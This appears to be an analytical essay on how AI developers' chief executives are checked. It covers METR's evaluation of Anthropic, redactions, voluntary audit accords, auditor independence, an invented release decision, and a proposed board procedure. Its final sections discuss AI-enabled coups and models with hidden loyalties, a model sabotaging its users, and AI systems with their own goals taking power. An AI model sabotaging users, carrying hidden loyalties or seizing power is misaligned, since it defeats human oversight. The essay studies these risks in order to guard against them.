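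### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators do not depend on a developer's chief executive for promotion, but they need access to its models and internal data. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, including data on unreleased models. But METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out.

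METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of what models can do.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
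|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The figure in the last row may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because the company tunes its models to such tests less than its rivals do. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this guess very uncertain.

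### The sentence missing from the August report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two, the company's threshold. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

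The missing sentence contains no obvious trade secret, so confidentiality is a poor explanation for leaving it out. Somebody may have cut it just to shorten the text. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, so Anthropic does not appear to have hidden a serious danger. Outsiders learned about the omission only because METR had read both versions.

An earlier review shows how much readers can miss if they see only the public report. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.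 A board that relied only on the February report would have been right about the risk for inadequate reasons, and might have trusted the same kind of survey next time.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, report that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers therefore have to trust METR on one of the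 most important questions in the assessment.

The redactions had mattered much less in March 2026. METR (2026) counted five in its review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, and judged that disclosing them would not have helped the public much. The November assessment covered more sensitive material, so the increase alone does not show that secrecy is growing.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how AI speeds up research could help careless rivals. But a leader who wanted to avoid embarrassment or protect a commercial lead could give the same reason. Anthropic could address this by giving the full text to readers who have no commercial use for the secrets, such as its trustees. Its charter could entitle them to an unredacted copy of every outside review.

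### Whether METR can act as a check

On October 15, while METR was still at work, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

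According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. METR does well on the financial part of this test. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it.

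In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

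METR's November publications, which came out after Gyges wrote, weaken the claim about independence. METR criticised Anthropic's public wording during the company's stock market listing, when criticism was especially inconvenient. The objection about authority still stands. Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. A leader who had drifted could decline to renew METR's arrangement. The company could make that harder by signing a multi-year contract that only the trust's directors could end.

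### The White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that included outside audits. On December 3 they agreed to dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
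| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Each company chooses its own auditor and will normally pay for the audit. METR's unpaid work at Anthropic is an exception. Whether the new internal teams restrain a chief executive will depend largely on whether they report to the board committee or to the chief executive.

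All of this is voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the approach as self-regulation. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The "key areas" that the internal controls must monitor are also not fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a friendly firm for a narrow review that ends after the company's next release.

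### What happens when a company pays its auditor

Financial auditors have worked under this arrangement for nearly a century. US laws of 1933 and 1934 led listed companies to have independent accountants check their books, but the companies chose and paid the accountants. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

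Enron alone does not establish that the fees corrupted the audit, and researchers who studied many companies reached different conclusions. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies paying their auditors more for non-audit services showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. The same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that such fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Auditors' concern for their reputation can offset their wish to please a client.

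In 2002, before researchers had reached agreement, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which took the choice of auditor away from executives and gave it to a committee of independent directors. The act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the lead audit partner to change every five years, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Even so, the board's inspectors estimated that in 46% of the audits they reviewed for 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors pick many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

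The best test of who should choose and pay auditors is an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, published in 2013, with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Unlike the studies of Indonesian and Brazilian officials, it varied who picked the auditor. The factories normally hired private auditors to measure their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

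Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the selection of better auditors can't fully explain the difference. Because the researchers changed several things together, we don't know how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

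AI developers could copy this design by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the evaluators. Repeat measurements would be harder to arrange. An engineer can check a factory's emissions by measuring them again, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and no accounting-style standards yet exist for settling such disagreements. A company that chooses its own evaluator could pick one whose honest opinion suits it, so independent assignment matters more for AI than for factory emissions.

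### Regulators and legislators who ask for documents

A regulator with legal powers can obtain information without the company's consent. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. These duties help, but the company writes all the reports and summaries itself, and a leader who does not recognise an incident will not report it.

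The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU AI Act. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company for supplying misleading information. The threat of a fine gives staff who prepare the documents a reason to resist a leader who wants them to leave something out. The Commission still has to know what to ask for, which is one reason it opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in November 2025.

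British legislators have already asked for the evidence behind METR's assessment. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In its reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company broadly accepts METR's conclusions but refuses to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," the company writes, calling this a trade-off it continues to assess. The reply does not address METR's criticism of the August risk report.

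Byrne (2026) replied the same day, December 4, in a letter under the same title. He argued that the case against publishing the material did not apply to showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. His point is hard to answer on Anthropic's stated grounds, since a committee of legislators does not train AI models, though it might leak the material. Commons committees can formally demand papers, but they have little power over foreign executives, and Mark Zuckerberg declined to appear before one in 2018. The US Congress can issue subpoenas that courts will enforce, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. Until a legislature uses such a power, Anthropic's leaders decide who may check the evidence about how fast the company's research is accelerating.

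## One release decision under four sets of rules

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but a company may have only a few days to decide whether to release a model. That leaves little besides the existing rules to restrain a chief executive. An invented case illustrates how much the details of those rules can affect the decision.

Suppose a company has finished a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon if its safeguards failed. The company requires the safeguards to block at least 990 of 1,000 attempts to get such help. In the test they block 985, and engineers need six weeks to fix the problem. A rival will launch a similar model in one week, and the chief executive wants to release before the rival does.

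The chief executive can reasonably argue that the failure may have been bad luck, since safeguards that blocked exactly 99% of attempts in the long run would score this badly about 8% of the time. But retesting also gives weaker safeguards more chances to pass by luck. If the true blocking rate is 98.5%, each new test has about a 12% chance of producing a pass, and a company that ran five more would get at least one pass about 46% of the time. A leader could then report the pass and sincerely believe that the failure was a fluke.

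### Who gains and who bears the risk

The amounts in this example are invented. Releasing now instead of in six weeks raises the company's value by $2 billion. It also adds a 1% chance of an attack that would cost outsiders $500 billion and the company $100 billion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) would class that damage as "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The chief executive owns 2% of the shares.

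| | Gain from releasing now | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | $40 million | $20 million | +$20 million |
| All shareholders, including the chief executive | $2 billion | $1 billion | +$1 billion |
| Everyone else | None counted | $5 billion | −$5 billion |

This is moral hazard, because the people who gain from the risk bear only a sixth of the expected loss. Let *G* be the company's gain, *L* its loss if the attack happens, *H* the harm to outsiders and *p* the added chance of an attack. Shareholders come out ahead if

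*p* < *G* / *L* = 2%

but the world as a whole comes out ahead only if

*p* < *G* / (*L* + *H*) ≈ 0.33%

If some of the $2 billion is business taken from the rival, the world's threshold is lower still. Between the two thresholds, even a chief executive who had not drifted and faithfully served shareholders would release a model that the public would be better off waiting for.

Drift widens the gap. Suppose launching first also brings the chief executive status worth *B*, and *s* is their share of the company. They then gain from a release if

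*p* < *G* / *L* + *B* / (*sL*)

If the status is worth $30 million to them, the threshold rises to 3.5%. It would rise only to about 2.1% for a chief executive who valued the status equally but owned half the company, because they would lose much more in an attack.

Nobody can measure *p* precisely. Slightly more optimistic assumptions could lower the estimate from 1% to 0.3%, which would make the release look good for everyone, and no test result could prove the lower number wrong.

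### The release under three existing kinds of control

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | One controlling founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | An internal advisory group | Staff who write the risk report | Anyone the founder asks |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The founder |
| Who knows | The advisory group, and the safety committee if company leaders brief it | Both officers, and directors and trustees if someone briefs them | Those the founder tells |
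| Who can block | The safety committee | A majority of the board, and sometimes the trustees | Nobody inside the company for long |
| Who can change the rule | The chief executive, unless the committee steps in | The board, after consulting the trust | The founder |

At OpenAI, the test result would go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which could recommend a delay, a more limited release or further tests. Sam Altman or his designee appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. Altman or his designee can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster" a decision.

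Altman could not yet use the exception that applies when a rival has a model with weaker safeguards, because OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has developed or released one. He might be able to use it a week later, but for now he would have to accept the remaining risk himself. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company would have to record why the risk was acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. People who work for Altman would write this justification, and the framework does not require anyone independent to approve it before the launch.

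Altman might find it easier to lower the pass mark. OpenAI's staff choose a threshold for each safeguard when they plan a release, so moving it from 99% to 98% might not count as changing the published framework. If it did, the advisory group would make a recommendation and Altman would decide. The company presents material changes to its governance framework to the safety committee "for oversight" and publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update, which could be three weeks after the launch. OpenAI has loosened a release rule before. In April 2025 it dropped its promise not to release any model above "medium" risk, a decision that split safety experts, according to Fortune (2025).

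The safety committee could still halt the release if it learned about the failed test, but OpenAI's own leaders are responsible for briefing it on major releases. An employee could also ask for a summary of the test results and warn the committee. Outside assessors would have more trouble finding out. In November 2026 OpenAI invited four organisations to place staff inside the company, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who says none of them can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage the person who knows that someone reran the test from contacting them.

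OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a real case in which the company delayed parts of the Astra model's development and release for several weeks before judging the safeguards sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for that test, so outsiders cannot tell whether 91.5% met a target set in advance. It also did not name the people who made the final judgment.

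The chief executive also controls the resources for this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

At Anthropic, the approvals required would depend largely on how the chief executive justified the release. Neither of the policy's duties to delay applies, because the invented model does not cross the threshold for automating AI research. The trustees and the board would both have to approve the risk report if it relied heavily on the rival's launch, but not if it relied on the argument that the failed test was bad luck. A drifting leader would prefer the bad-luck argument and might well believe it.

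The trustees receive regular briefings and can request an outside review, but few reviews would finish within a week. Anthropic lets employees ask informally about possible breaches of its policy, which gives a worried tester an easy way to raise a concern. A majority of the directors could order a delay if they heard about the problem and met in time. Changing the policy would require the board's approval, but another revision would not look unusual, since Anthropic issued four versions between February and May 2026. Its current leaders would probably wait, because they paused general releases in November, but a later leader would not have to.

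In a company that one founder controls, directors who objected could resign in public, but the founder could replace them. California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework is $1 million. The company gains 2,000 times that from the release, and the founder could avoid the fine by rewriting the framework first. One advantage of this arrangement is that a founder who wanted to wait could refuse impatient investors just as easily, without a leak or a deadlock.

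### A procedure built for the purpose

A better procedure would give the decision to directors whom the chief executive did not choose and who own no shares. Suppose there are four of them. The procedure would have seven parts:

1. Before testing starts, the four directors fix the pass mark, the number of attempts and the rules for any retest.
2. A head of testing, whom they appoint and pay, sends them and the chief executive the results at the same time and proposes release or delay.
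3. Anyone who would gain financially from the release can argue for it but cannot vote.
4. Each director writes down an estimate of the risk, with reasons, before they discuss it.
5. A model that fails must wait unless three of the four vote to override the result.
6. The company reports an override to its regulator immediately and to the public within 30 days.
7. A looser rule takes effect after 90 days and never applies to a model already in training. A stricter rule takes effect at once.

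Each part addresses a particular way for a leader to drift, and each has a cost.

| Part | Drift it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | Reinterpreting a bad result to protect a profit | Speed, because an outdated test can hold up a safe model |
| Separate proposer | Controlling what the deciders hear | Speed, because executives and testers must settle disputes formally |
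| Recusal | Favoring one's own wealth | Deadlock, if too few informed people can vote |
| Written reasons | A slow, sincere lowering of standards | Leaks, because the records describe weaknesses |
| Independent override | Relying on allies to approve an exception | Deadlock, if the directors split evenly |
| Disclosure | Hiding exceptions to protect status | Leaks, because attackers learn where to look |
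| Delayed rule changes | Rewriting rules to gain control or permit one release | Speed, because a bad rule stays in force for months |

The recusal rule has to cover owning the company's stock, which Delaware law does not normally count as a conflict, so the company would have to pay the four directors in cash. The written estimates matter most over several years. If the directors rejected a 1% risk one year and accepted it two years later, a reader could see that their standard had changed and ask why.

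In the invented case, the head of testing would propose a delay, and the four directors would hear about the failure on the same day as the chief executive. The rules might allow one retest with 4,000 attempts. Safeguards with a true rate of 98.5% would then have less than a 1% chance of passing by luck, down from about 12%. If the model failed again, the company could fix it or ask permission to offer it only to vetted customers, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The chief executive could also ask for an override. Directors without shares have no financial reason to use the shareholders' 2% threshold instead of the world's 0.33%.

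The directors may have the opposite bias, however, because the public would blame them for a disaster but would hardly notice if a useful product arrived six weeks late. Suppose some narrow failures add a 1% risk, so that waiting saves the world $4 billion, while others add only 0.1%, so that waiting costs it $1.4 billion. Without overrides, the procedure would be worthwhile only if more than about 26% of narrow failures were the dangerous kind. Letting the directors override failures would lower that threshold if they could tell the two kinds apart.

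Delaying a release can be dangerous, for example when the new version repairs a security flaw, so the directors should be able to vote within a day. OpenAI already uses a faster rule of this kind in its research. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't need to persuade the chief executive first. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

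Nobody has tested the whole procedure. Audit experiments support using independent testers, but there is less evidence that written reasons change what leaders do. The rules belong in the charter, with a clause that requires the four directors' consent to any change. OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust could choose those directors. A controlling founder would have to give up the votes needed to remove them. The founder is most likely to agree to this early, before anyone knows which release the procedure will delay.

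### Four checks that fail together

A company may point to several checks and argue that one will catch what another misses. That works only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an internal safety group, outside assessors, a board committee and a regulator each miss 30% of dangerous releases. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four miss the same one is

0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or 0.81%

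If they always fail together, the chance is 30%, and three of the four checks add nothing.

Even occasional dependence does a lot of damage. Suppose the checks succeed or fail together in a quarter of cases and are independent in the rest. All four then fail with probability

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.0081 ≈ 8.1%

which is ten times the figure for fully independent checks.

In the release case, the most likely common cause is the testing report. If it includes the one test the model passed and omits the failures, everyone who relies on it will probably approve the release. Staff, directors and outside experts may also accept the same bad argument, without anyone deceiving them, because they share the belief that the rival is reckless.

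Adding a fifth check based on the same report would leave the failure rate at 30%. Giving one of the four checks its own source of information would cut the rate to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, even if the other three still failed together. The purpose-built procedure is weak here because the directors depend on the head of testing for information. An outside evaluator who repeated a random tenth of the attempts would give them a second source.

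*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on civilian control of armed forces that rely on AI, similarly argues that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can disable every path to recovery. Mathematicians call this a hitting-set problem. A company can apply the idea by listing every way to stop a release and the people who could disable each one, then looking for the smallest group that could disable them all.

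At the founder-controlled company, one person can disable all the internal checks. At OpenAI, formally disabling both the advisory group and the safety committee would take the chief executive and most of the Foundation's board. But if the committee hears only what the chief executive's staff tell it, one person may be enough in practice.

### When a leader wants to use AI to take power

The procedure so far assumes that the leader wants to release something. A leader who wanted to use AI to seize power might prefer to keep the best model inside the company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger, and Davidson discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). People who try to take over a country normally need the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could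 do enough of the soldiers' and officials' work, a small group would no longer need so many people's consent.

Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems that obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI abilities. A takeover might also happen without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how governments could come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research finding that democracies now erode more often through leaders in office expanding their own powers than through classic coups. This slower expansion of power looks more like self-serving drift than a coup does.

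Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone take power illegitimately, including the developers' own leaders. They also want companies to inspect models for hidden loyalties, protect them against tampering, and share information about the models' abilities and use. They recommend that several groups have access to the most powerful abilities and that governments avoid depending on one supplier.

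The purpose-built procedure could support these safeguards if it also covered large internal uses of AI and any change to whom a model obeys. A chief executive who wanted a model to follow their orders above everyone else's would then need somebody else to propose the change and the four directors to approve it. The company would keep records of such changes where no executive could delete them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already covers some AI agents used only inside the company, and it requires safeguards against malicious insiders for models with "Critical" abilities. But the chief executive or a designee decides whether those safeguards are good enough, so the requirement offers little protection against a malicious chief executive.

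A leader planning to seize power might ignore the procedure, and disclosure after 30 days is useless if the attempt has succeeded by then. But the leader would have to break a clear rule early, when engineers could refuse to help and directors could call the authorities. People are more likely to resist if they know that others have seen the same breach. The safeguards that need no vote, such as a model's refusal or a record sent automatically to outsiders, would matter most.

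Those safeguards have problems too. Whoever controls a model's training may be able to remove its refusals, and inspectors may miss a hidden loyalty. A model might also misjudge whether an order is legitimate and refuse a lawful one in an emergency. Designers could reduce this risk by limiting refusals to clear cases and having the model refer doubtful ones to several people, though a leader might then try to choose those people.

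Sharing access has a different drawback in that it makes theft and misuse more likely. Giving a government more control over AI could also strengthen a head of state who already commands an army. Access for courts, legislators and independent evaluators would spread power more widely than access for the executive branch alone.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They also call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A drifting leader cannot abolish competition by changing a company's charter. But competition is also why the chief executive in the invented case wants to release an unsafe model, and it would offer little protection if one developer got far ahead of the rest.

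Leaders may have a selfish reason to accept limits on their own use of AI. A leader who used AI to seize power would have to give AI systems enormous authority, with few people left to supervise them. If those systems had goals of their own, the leader could lose power to them.
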